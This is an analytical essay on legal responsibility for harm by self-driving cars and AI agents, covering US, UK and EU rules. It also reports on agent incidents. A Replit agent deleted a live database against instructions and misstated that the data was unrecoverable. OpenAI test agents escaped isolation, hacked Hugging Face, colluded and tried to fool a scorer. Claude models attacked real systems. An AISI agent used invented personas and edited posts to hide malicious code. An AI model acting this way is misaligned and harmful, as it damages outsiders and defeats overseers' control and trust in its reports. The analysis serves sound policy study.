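In November 2015, Google asked NHTSA how a car it had designed without a steering wheel or pedals could meet federal safety standards written for human drivers. The regulations defined the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control, and nobody in this car could fit that definition. NHTSA (2016) replied in February that it would treat the self-driving system as the driver in Google's design. It reasoned that if no occupant can drive the car, the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

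The letter had a narrow effect because it interpreted standards for building vehicles, such as where to put a warning light so that the driver can see it. Even under those standards, calling the software the driver did not solve all of Google's problems. One standard required a foot-operated brake, which software could not use, so NHTSA said it would have to change the rule or grant an exemption.

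The letter did not make the software answerable for crashes. Google still had to certify that its cars met the standards and make sure they had no safety defects. Anthony Foxx, then Transportation Secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove the cars were safe, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

### Tickets for empty cars

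Traffic police have a more practical problem, because an empty car has no driver to ticket. In 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn and could only report it to the company. California had already passed a law on this, AB 1777, but its main provisions did not take effect until 1 July 2026. An officer who sees a car break a traffic law while its automation is on can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

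According to the *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the officer leaves the notice of noncompliance in the car with its registration papers or gives it to the company. The company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer thought the car's driving was dangerous. A company that misses the deadline may lose its permit or have it restricted.

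The notice carries no fine, though a human driver would normally have to pay one for the same U-turn. Critics quoted by Land Line complained that AB 1777 doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to report one. The DMV's memo specifies only what happens if a company fails to report one. But the notices may help the DMV find a fault that affects a whole fleet, and its power over permits can cost a company far more than a fine.

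Under a 2017 Texas law, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the vehicle's operator while the system is on, whether or not the owner is in the car. This rule applies only to deciding whether the car has obeyed traffic law. Holding the owner responsible rather than the manufacturer makes little difference for driverless taxis, since one company usually builds and owns the system. But if carmakers begin selling Level 4 cars to the public, the buyer might count as the owner and get a ticket for a mistake in software that they can't inspect. In California, the notice would go to the manufacturer.

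### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further than these American rules by dividing a driver's legal duties among several parties. Every vehicle that the government authorises as self-driving must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which will probably be the manufacturer or software developer in most cases. This entity has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally, and it must have a good reputation and sound finances. On journeys with nobody ready to take control, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems.

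The government may require either company to nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company gives regulators. This person could become a scapegoat, like the manager who signs for a fleet but can't take it out of service. But the nomination does not relieve the company of its own duties.

Some authorised vehicles will still have someone in the driver's seat. While the car's authorised self-driving feature is on, the Act calls this person the "user-in-charge" if they could take control but are not controlling the car. If the car then runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence, even if they were not watching the road.

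There are several exceptions to this immunity:

- The car has asked the user to take over, and the time it must allow for this has run out.
- The user has left the car parked illegally and walked away.
- Somebody has not paid a road toll or charge.
- The user has tampered with the car, or knows that somebody else has, so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

The immunity covers only the way the car drives, so a drunk user could still be committing an offence. In court, users have to prove that they were in charge as the Act defines it and that the time to take over had not run out, and they may need the company's data to do it.

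The Act describes a vehicle as "committing" a traffic infraction if it does something that would be an offence with an individual in control. No court tries the car, but the infraction gives the government grounds to suspend, change or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. According to Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation*, companies that breach the rules can also face fines and orders to put things right. When deciding whether there was an infraction, officials must assume that nothing can be proved about the imaginary driver's state of mind, so a car can't commit an offence that requires intention. This fits Johnson's view.

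The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate what caused an incident but do not decide who is to blame or who is liable. People often confuse these three questions after a crash.

#### Whether the Act is in force

Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but most of these rules were not yet in force in 2026. By June 2026, neither the authorisation scheme nor the user-in-charge's immunity had begun. The government can't authorise a vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and in October 2026 it was still considering responses to a draft, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The government aims to implement the Act fully in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*. Until then, Britain has no users-in-charge, and a Tesla owner using Autopilot there counts as a driver.

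Permits for automated passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026). From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. This restriction could help at Level 2, where a driver who believes such a description may stop watching the road.

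### The same collision at Level 2 and Level 4

Suppose that the British Act is fully in force and a car's software mistakes a red light for a green one. The car drives through the junction and breaks a cyclist's leg. In one version, the car has Level 2 driver assistance, and a teacher in the driver's seat is looking at a shop window. In the other, the car is an authorised Level 4 taxi, and the teacher is looking at the same window from the back seat.

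| Question | Level 2 car | Level 4 taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for passing the red light in Britain? | The teacher, as the driver | The authorised self-driving entity, which may face sanctions |
| Who compensates the cyclist in Britain? | The teacher, through her insurer, and perhaps the manufacturer | The taxi's insurer |
| Who would get the ticket or notice in California? | The teacher | The manufacturer |
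| Who would get the ticket in Texas? | The teacher | The owner of the driving system |

At Level 2, the cyclist would have to show that the teacher was negligent, which should be easy if she was looking at a shop. To claim against the manufacturer, the cyclist would have to prove that the software was defective. At Level 4, an Act of 2018 makes the insurer pay when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and the cyclist doesn't have to prove that anybody was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the software's developer. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) explains that the payment may be lower if the cyclist was partly at fault.

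In California, the cyclist would sue the taxi company or the manufacturer under ordinary liability law. The manufacturer must have $5 million available through insurance, a bond or its own funds, according to AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)*. At Level 2, the cyclist could sue both the teacher and the manufacturer, and a jury might divide the fault between them, as the Key Largo jury did.

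If the teacher were instead sitting in the driver's seat of a car that doesn't require her to watch the road, she would be a user-in-charge in Britain. She would have the same steering wheel and brake pedal as the Level 2 driver, but would commit no offence by letting the car pass the light.

If the cyclist had died, the difference would be greater. The Level 2 driver could face a charge of causing death by careless driving. The 2024 Act makes it an offence to use a driverless car without a licensed operator, or to illegally create a hazard that makes an authorised car break a traffic rule and kill somebody. Giving false safety information that leads to a death can also be a crime. None of these offences covers an honest mistake in the software. A company could still face a charge of corporate manslaughter if its senior managers had been grossly negligent, but otherwise the family might receive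 compensation without anyone being guilty of a crime.

So the British rules leave room for something like the responsibility gap, but only in criminal law. They ensure that somebody pays, which matters most to an injured cyclist, but they allow for crashes in which nobody deserves punishment.

### The defence that the machine acted alone

A company with no operator to blame might try to blame its software. Air Canada came close to this in a dispute with Jake Moffatt, who used its website in 2022 to book a flight after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada refused the claim because its policy required passengers to apply before they travelled, and it argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to that policy.

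In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada had denied liability for information given by its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) repeats a news report that attributes the separate-entity wording to the airline, but the tribunal used it to describe the airline's argument.

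The tribunal said the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and found that the company had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. This fits well with the view that machines are only tools. But the airline would probably have lost even if the chatbot had been more like an employee, because companies are usually responsible for what their staff tell customers. The claim was also small, and other courts don't have to follow the decision.

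Since 1 January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system, and is sued over harm it allegedly caused, from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, AB 316, on 13 October 2025. It was a precaution, since the committee had found no case in which such a defence succeeded.

AB 316 removes one defense, but plaintiffs still have to prove the rest of their case, so the law does less than its supporters or opponents sometimes suggest. The law firm Baker Botts writes that if AI can't be accountable, accountability shifts to those who built, modified or deployed it. The technology lobby TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that companies would be unable to present any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text, the California Legislature's *Assembly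 Bill No. 316* (2025), seems to meet this concern because it still lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether anyone could have foreseen the harm, and other people's share of the fault.

The exception for foreseeability could matter a great deal. Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to manage invoices, and the agent deletes a customer's records in a way that no careful firm could have expected. The firm can't argue in its defense that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion. If the customer is suing for negligence, the firm might win on that argument. Matthias's gap therefore remains under AB 316 in some negligence cases, although the customer may have other claims, such as breach of contract.

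Even if an AI agent really did choose a harmful action that nobody had ordered, the law would still bar its developer from using this as a defence. Legislators wanted companies to test their products and victims to have somebody to sue, and these are good reasons for the rule whatever AI systems turn out to be.

### Software as a defective product

The European Union instead treats software like any other product. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The old directive, from 1985, defined products as movable goods and electricity, so lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The new one explicitly includes software, whether people install it or use it online, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside commercial activity.

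Someone seeking compensation must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer normally has a defence if the defect appeared after the sale, but not if it came from software still under the manufacturer's control, such as an update.

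This changes the outcome in one of Matthias's examples, the robot pet that teaches itself to gallop and injures a child. The family would not need to show that anyone at the company could have predicted the gallop. They could argue that a toy that can learn to run into children is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. The company might escape liability if it proved that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products.

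The directive also helps people who can't find out how a complicated machine works. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume that the defect exists unless the company proves otherwise. In the sub-postmasters' cases, by contrast, English courts had presumed that the computer system was working properly.

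### Whether these laws support the tool view

A defender of the tool view can point out that all of these rules hold a person or a company responsible. NHTSA's letter calls the system that drives the car "an item of motor vehicle equipment", and the California committee wrote that people are responsible for harms they cause "regardless of the sophistication or autonomy of the tools they use". In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" who must make good the damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed such a law.

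But the same rules are hard to reconcile with the idea that a tool's user answers for it. The teacher in the back of the taxi was using it, and none of the laws holds her responsible for the red light. Britain will also protect her in the driver's seat if the car doesn't need her to watch the road. The rules treat her as not in control, and Bainbridge would probably have said the same of an operator who has nothing to do. For such cars, the law has largely abandoned the version of the tool view that blames the operator and kept one in which companies answer for what they build and run.

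That second version could remain true through almost any change in the machines. A legislature could keep making companies pay for harm caused by an AI agent that nobody could predict or stop, just as it makes employers pay for harm caused by their employees. Only people and companies would then be liable, but their liability would not show whether they could have prevented the harm.

London's first automated taxis show that legal responsibility can depend on which licence a company chooses. Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 with a licensed driver in every car. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that the cars run under ordinary private-hire licences, so the human driver remains legally responsible while the software drives. The companies could have applied for a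 new permit for trials with nobody at the wheel, but no operator in London had completed even the first stage of that process.

If one of these cars and a driverless taxi made the same mistake on the same street, the first case could end with a driver's conviction and the second with a sanction against a company. A later count of convictions would therefore reflect which licences the companies had used more than how often their software failed.

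## AI agents that acted beyond their instructions

An AI agent that goes beyond its instructions can do many more kinds of harm than a driverless car that goes wrong, because an agent can write programs, send messages and log in to other people's computers. The cases that companies and governments reported in 2025 and 2026 range from spying, which people had told an AI model to do, to break-ins that nobody wanted.

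Agents often write out their reasoning before each step, in text that developers call a chain of thought. In many of these cases, this gives investigators evidence that a car's data recorder doesn't provide. The text may leave out what produced the next action, but it shows what information the agent had and whether the agent mentioned a rule before breaking it.

### Spies who used an AI model

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its AI model Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Human operators chose about 30 targets, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the technical work. The operators stepped in at a few points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to attacking it. A few of the attacks succeeded.

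The evidence against the group came from Anthropic's own records of how the group had used Claude. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could not easily check who was behind the campaign. But if Anthropic's account is right, people wanted the harm and picked the victims, so they deserve the blame however much of the work Claude did.

This fits the tool view well, but it would fit almost any other view too. Someone who hires a burglar is also to blame for the burglary, even though the burglar isn't a tool. The campaign shows that people can direct an AI model to do harm, but not that such models do harm only when people direct them.

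### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a network for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing more without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that he could not recover the data, though he was able to restore it.

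Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. His engineers began separating customers' development databases from their live ones, so that an agent working in development couldn't damage live data. By choosing that remedy, Replit in effect accepted that its design had given the agent too much access.

The public evidence was Lemkin's record of his conversation with the agent, in which the agent wrote that it had panicked. That statement is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a language model will produce a plausible explanation of its conduct when asked, and this agent had just been wrong about whether the data could be restored.

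Lemkin had tried to control the agent in the way its makers intended, by giving it an instruction in plain English, so it's hard to call this misuse. He was more like a driver whose brakes don't always work. A defender of the tool view can still reasonably say that nobody should let an experimental program near live data.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specific weakness in a program to reach a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. They got around both restrictions and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models.

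Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

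The attack didn't help the agents with their tasks. They had already worked out the flags by a shortcut. They had inferred from a published paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would also check how they found each flag, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags days earlier.

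OpenAI clearly instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, and many agents wrote that it was not. One noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These records contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion, made in July before the records were public, that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may still be right, since the agents were seeking information.

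A few agents refused to take part. One wrote that the others' conduct was "clearly unethical" and that it would not join them. Some of the attackers also refused to do certain things. The agent that found working Hugging Face credentials for the others vetoed a plan to email a researcher asking for access to a dataset, because it considered this manipulating someone outside the test. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. The investigators found at most six that had considered alerting a human, and none that had done so.

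#### Who took the blame

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. After OpenAI came forward on 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent". That leaves open whether OpenAI was careless.

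OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it ran the test without many of the protections it gives its customers. It did not use its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had also seen agents leaving each other messages in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how far this had gone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these missed warnings as the main news in OpenAI's technical report.

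But OpenAI also found fault with the models. It calls their behaviour misaligned, meaning it differed from what the developer wanted, and says they took "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that this was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The Townhall article that called the break-in a human failure therefore gives half of OpenAI's explanation.

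### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look through its own tests. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. The systems belonged to three organisations, none of which had noticed the break-ins.

In these tests too, Claude was looking for a flag. Anthropic had told it that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic calls this a misconfiguration.

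Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

- Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked the same company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually wrote that the company's systems were real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
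- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. Early on, it had written that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise, it stopped.

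Anthropic considers these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test). It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident database, gives the models an even smaller role. The entry describes a malfunction "due to misconfiguration", and its summary does not mention that one model stopped and another carried on.

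Anthropic's explanation accounts well for much of what happened. Suppose a film crew tells an actor that a gun is empty, and he fires it and injures someone. Most people would blame whoever loaded it. Claude was in a similar position when it attacked systems that Anthropic had told it were imaginary. But Opus 4.7 continued its attack after writing that its target was real, which is more like an actor who notices the bullet, decides it must be in the script and pulls the trigger. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 went further than it should have, whatever the model had concluded about its surroundings.

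The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, which its first search had missed and which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), all four happened in tests built by the same partner, with internet access mistakenly left open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

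The presence of the same fault in all four cases isn't strong evidence that the fault was to blame, because Anthropic was searching for runs in which Claude had reached the internet and could hardly have found one without a connection. A better test would be to count how often Claude kept to the exercise across all runs with the faulty connection.

### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models for the government. In late July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

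In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to accept it. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm. The two Sheffield academics were writing about this test.

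AISI took much of the responsibility itself. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and nobody monitored the exercise as it ran. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought models with safety training needed that instruction. These agents therefore went beyond their instructions, unlike Replit's and OpenAI's agents, which disobeyed theirs.

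This case also involved a misconfiguration. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the exercise only by going outside it. AISI says this "does not fully explain the behaviours", because an agent acted the same way in other runs where it had the instructions it needed.

The results also differed greatly between models. AISI gives most of these numbers, and the others follow by subtraction.

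| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

This is a rough version of the substitution test, with models in place of operators. Most models in a similar position did nothing wrong, which suggests that both the open internet and something about Mythos 5 mattered.

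The comparison has weaknesses. The faulty prompt affected only some runs, and the less capable models may have stayed within the exercise because they couldn't do anything else. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. So nine runs out of 43 isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere.

### What a misconfiguration explains

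People use "misconfiguration" in these cases much as they use "human error" after a crash. Both terms are usually accurate, and both identify something people did wrong and can correct. But either term can also end an inquiry before anyone asks what the machine did.

The human mistakes blamed for car crashes and for the 2026 break-ins come at different points in the chain of events. Investigators in the survey behind the 94% figure usually chose the last failure before a crash as its critical reason, and that failure was nearly always a driver's. In the break-ins, the last failure was the agent's. An investigator who applied the survey's rule to the Hugging Face break-in would record the agents' decision to attack as the critical reason and OpenAI's missing safeguards as associated factors. People who blame a human for the break-in are therefore tracing it to an earlier step than they do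 for a crash.

There may be good reasons to look for earlier causes. A company can close an open connection in an afternoon, and Reason and Dekker recommended looking further back. But they did so to add causes to the operator's mistake, and neither suggested leaving the mistake out.

The parallel with human error also fails, because a misconfiguration explains only why an action was possible. When a driver looks at a phone and drifts across the road, the glance explains the drift. But if a shop's owner forgets to lock up and a passer-by steals the till, the unlocked door explains only how the thief got in. Most people who walked past that night did not go in, so an explanation of the theft must also cover why this person did.

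| Case | What made the action possible | What might explain the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could alter the live database | Unknown; the agent's own explanation is unreliable |
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in the barriers and missing safeguards | Impossible tasks, training that rewarded cheating and encouragement from other agents |
| Anthropic | An internet connection left open by mistake | False information in the prompt, until the model found that its target was real |
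| AISI | Internet access granted on purpose and filters switched off | A hard task and, in some runs, a faulty prompt |

Anthropic's cases are the closest to the crash reports, because its mistake also gave Claude false information, which helps explain Claude's choice. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through flaws that nobody knew about, not through a connection left open by accident, so the word "mistake" hardly applies to OpenAI. Anthropic points out this difference.

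In an initial search of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that any agent had hacked an outsider. This seems to support the view that careful testers can prevent such incidents. But even if the finding holds up, METR may have used different models or easier tasks, so its configuration alone may not explain the result.

### The reply that people chose the training

A defender of the tool view can answer that the agents chose as they did because of how people trained them.

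OpenAI found that during one of the training runs behind its research model, the agents increasingly tried to cheat by looking for hidden files or probing the systems around them. The training rewarded some of this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to do similar things in the tests. OpenAI also thinks the agents learned to contact one another without permission because it had trained them to work in teams on other tasks.

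The tasks mattered too. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident came from this group. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get, the model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

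So people had a great deal of influence over what these agents did, and OpenAI could have foreseen some of it. Developers have known for at least a decade that AI systems find ways to earn rewards without doing the task. OpenAI illustrates this with an old program that circled a boat-racing course collecting points and never finished the race. Nobody predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular. But OpenAI had seen its agents cheating and passing messages in May, so it can't plausibly claim that the trouble in July was unforeseeable, and there is not much of a responsibility gap here.

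This is a strong case for holding OpenAI responsible, but it supports the tool view only if a tool is something whose maker must answer for the damage it does. The agents were not tools in the sense of something their user controls, at least in that week of July. OpenAI chose the training but not the cheating, which it was trying to find and remove, and it learned what its agents had been doing by reading their records afterwards.

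The same applies to the claim that a tool has no goals of its own. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing its own goal, because even the models that went too far were trying to complete their assignments. That was broadly true of AISI's agents too. Some of OpenAI's agents are harder to fit into this description. OpenAI had told each of them to complete its own task and had not asked for volunteers to help the others. But several agreed when other agents asked them to try risky experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing but might help everybody else. One agent with plenty of time left wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational.

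The agents may have done this out of a habit of cooperation carried over from their training, which wouldn't require them to have minds or feelings. But a developer who wants to predict what an agent will do has to take such habits into account, wherever they came from.

### Who can examine the training

Outsiders have not been able to test whether training explains the behaviour. OpenAI set the scope of the work by Wijk and colleagues, who could not look into how the behaviour had arisen during training. They also couldn't run the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any important removals.

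The investigators had other difficulties that crash investigators don't face. There were about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it misled them. Some of the original agents had also been working out how to falsify their own records to fool the scorer. About 7% of the records contained false entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

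The NTSB could investigate Uber's crash in Tempe without the company's permission, but METR depends on companies inviting it. METR's investigators admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from doing so, though they stand by their conclusions. The public knows about these incidents mostly because the developers chose to disclose them, just as it once depended on Boeing and Tesla for early accounts of their crashes.

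METR has counted 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models and analyse the training data for the worst incidents.

Anthropic has partly done this. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees roughly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessors have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they may publish their findings on incidents there without Anthropic's approval, apart from limited redactions. If their access includes training data, they may be able to find out why Opus 4.7 continued after identifying a real target while the newer research model stopped.

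## Whether the past record predicts what more autonomous AI will do

The projection premise turns the accident record into a forecast about AI systems that are more capable and need less supervision than today's. Spelled out, the inference has three steps:

1. In most past harms involving machines, a person was at fault.
2. Whatever put a person at fault in those cases will also be present when AI does harm in future.
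3. Therefore a person will be at fault in most future harms involving AI.

The forecast depends on the second step, though people who argue this way seldom state it. Suppose a study had found that attendants caused most lift accidents, at a time when every lift had an attendant working the lever. The finding could have been accurate, and a building's owner could still have learned very little from it about automatic lifts.

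### Taking the operator away

Supervised cars resemble lifts with attendants. Suppose a car's software makes 1,000 dangerous mistakes over some distance, and the person in the driver's seat corrects 950 of them. The other 50 end in crashes. Because the driver failed to intervene each time, an investigator could truthfully record human error in all 50. If the company then removed the driver without changing the software, the same distance would produce 1,000 crashes, and operator error would explain none of them. The software would have to make a twentieth as many mistakes to be as safe without a driver as it had been with one.

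Nothing like this happened at Waymo, whose software was good enough to drive on most streets without a human driver. But Waymo's crash record no longer includes an operator. People still appear in most of the company's crash reports because the streets are full of other motorists. The failures at school buses and in closed freeway lanes, which a supervisor might have corrected, now count mostly as software failures. An agent working alone on a company's computers has no motorists around it, so the human errors behind its failures would mostly have to be those of the people who built it, set it up or gave it the task.

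A defender of the projection premise can reply that Waymo's cars have more autonomy than any Tesla and injure people about a fifth as often as human drivers do. This is the best evidence that more autonomy need not bring more harm. But in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of testing. Cruise ran cars at the same level of automation as Waymo, but it expanded more aggressively and had a worse safety record. Waymo's results therefore support a forecast about AI agents only if the developers of agents are as patient as Waymo was.

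### Many small harms and a few large ones

Even if people are at fault in most harmful incidents, they may not be at fault for most of the harm. Suppose human error causes 950 of 1,000 fatal accidents and software causes the other 50. Each accident kills one person, except one software failure that kills 2,000. People are then at fault for 95% of the accidents but only 32% of the deaths.

Three air disasters dominate MacKenzie's count of deaths involving computers, and he would have missed all of them if he had stopped at the end of 1978. They happened to fall under human-computer interaction, but they could have fallen under software, and the earlier record would not have predicted either outcome. Hundreds of millions of miles are not enough to establish how often Waymo's cars cause a death, so a few years of incidents with AI agents can hardly be enough to establish how often agents would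 cause a catastrophe.

Sceptics reply that anyone can imagine a disaster that has never happened, and that most such fears come to nothing. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who spent much of their careers examining predictions of environmental catastrophe, argues that new risks usually look more like old ones than people admit. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system causing a disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero but could find out more. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question.

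The sceptics are right that the lack of a past catastrophe is no evidence that one is coming. But the asteroid example is a better argument for studying the machines than for trusting the record. Astronomers resolved that risk by measuring the asteroid's path, and a list of earlier misses would not have helped them. The equivalent for AI would be testing what particular systems can do and how they behave when they meet an obstacle.

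### How far driving resembles other work

Driving is a bounded task. A car can steer, change speed and signal, all under traffic rules that also make other drivers fairly predictable. Engineers can measure its failures per mile. An AI agent with a computer and an internet connection can do almost anything a remote worker could, and nobody has a unit like the mile for comparing its mistakes with a person's.

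A car also doesn't look for ways around its limits. The Waymo that reached the edge of its permitted area in Miami stopped in a dangerous place, but it did not try to change the boundary. OpenAI's agents got around the limits of their test in July 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson writes that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses," whereas AI might help to build more powerful AI.

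One reply is that driving is less bounded than it seems, as flooded streets in Texas and failed traffic lights in San Francisco showed, and Waymo's cars still handle most situations. Another is that developers can limit what an agent can do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires (which security engineers call least privilege) and making its actions reversible where possible. They add that many jobs people want agents to do, such as booking travel, are far less dangerous than driving.

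These replies seem right for an agent that books flights and can't spend more than its user allows. They are less convincing for agents whose work requires broad access, such as those that write and run software. Even a well-chosen limit may fail if the agent is good at finding flaws in it. The break-in at Hugging Face does not prove that such limits always fail, because OpenAI had left out many of its usual protections.

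Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that not every use of AI will be like transport. When a car crashes, people can usually connect the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But after two decades of social media, researchers still disagree about which harms its recommendation software has caused. If future AI causes harm that is similarly hard to trace, there may be no agreed record on which to base predictions.

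### The case that people will keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is still the best case for projection because it gives a reason for the second step. They see AI as a "normal" technology, meaning a powerful and general one, like electricity, that people "can and should remain in control of". Their argument rests on this view of AI rather than on a count of accidents.

The argument starts from the delay between inventing an AI method and using it for something important. Companies have to build products, workers have to change their habits, and regulators have to approve the riskier uses. In medicine and criminal justice, organisations have kept using decades-old statistical methods long after more powerful ones appeared, largely for safety reasons. A system therefore has to work well on minor tasks before people trust it with major ones. The essay gives the example of a robot told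 to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run a factory.

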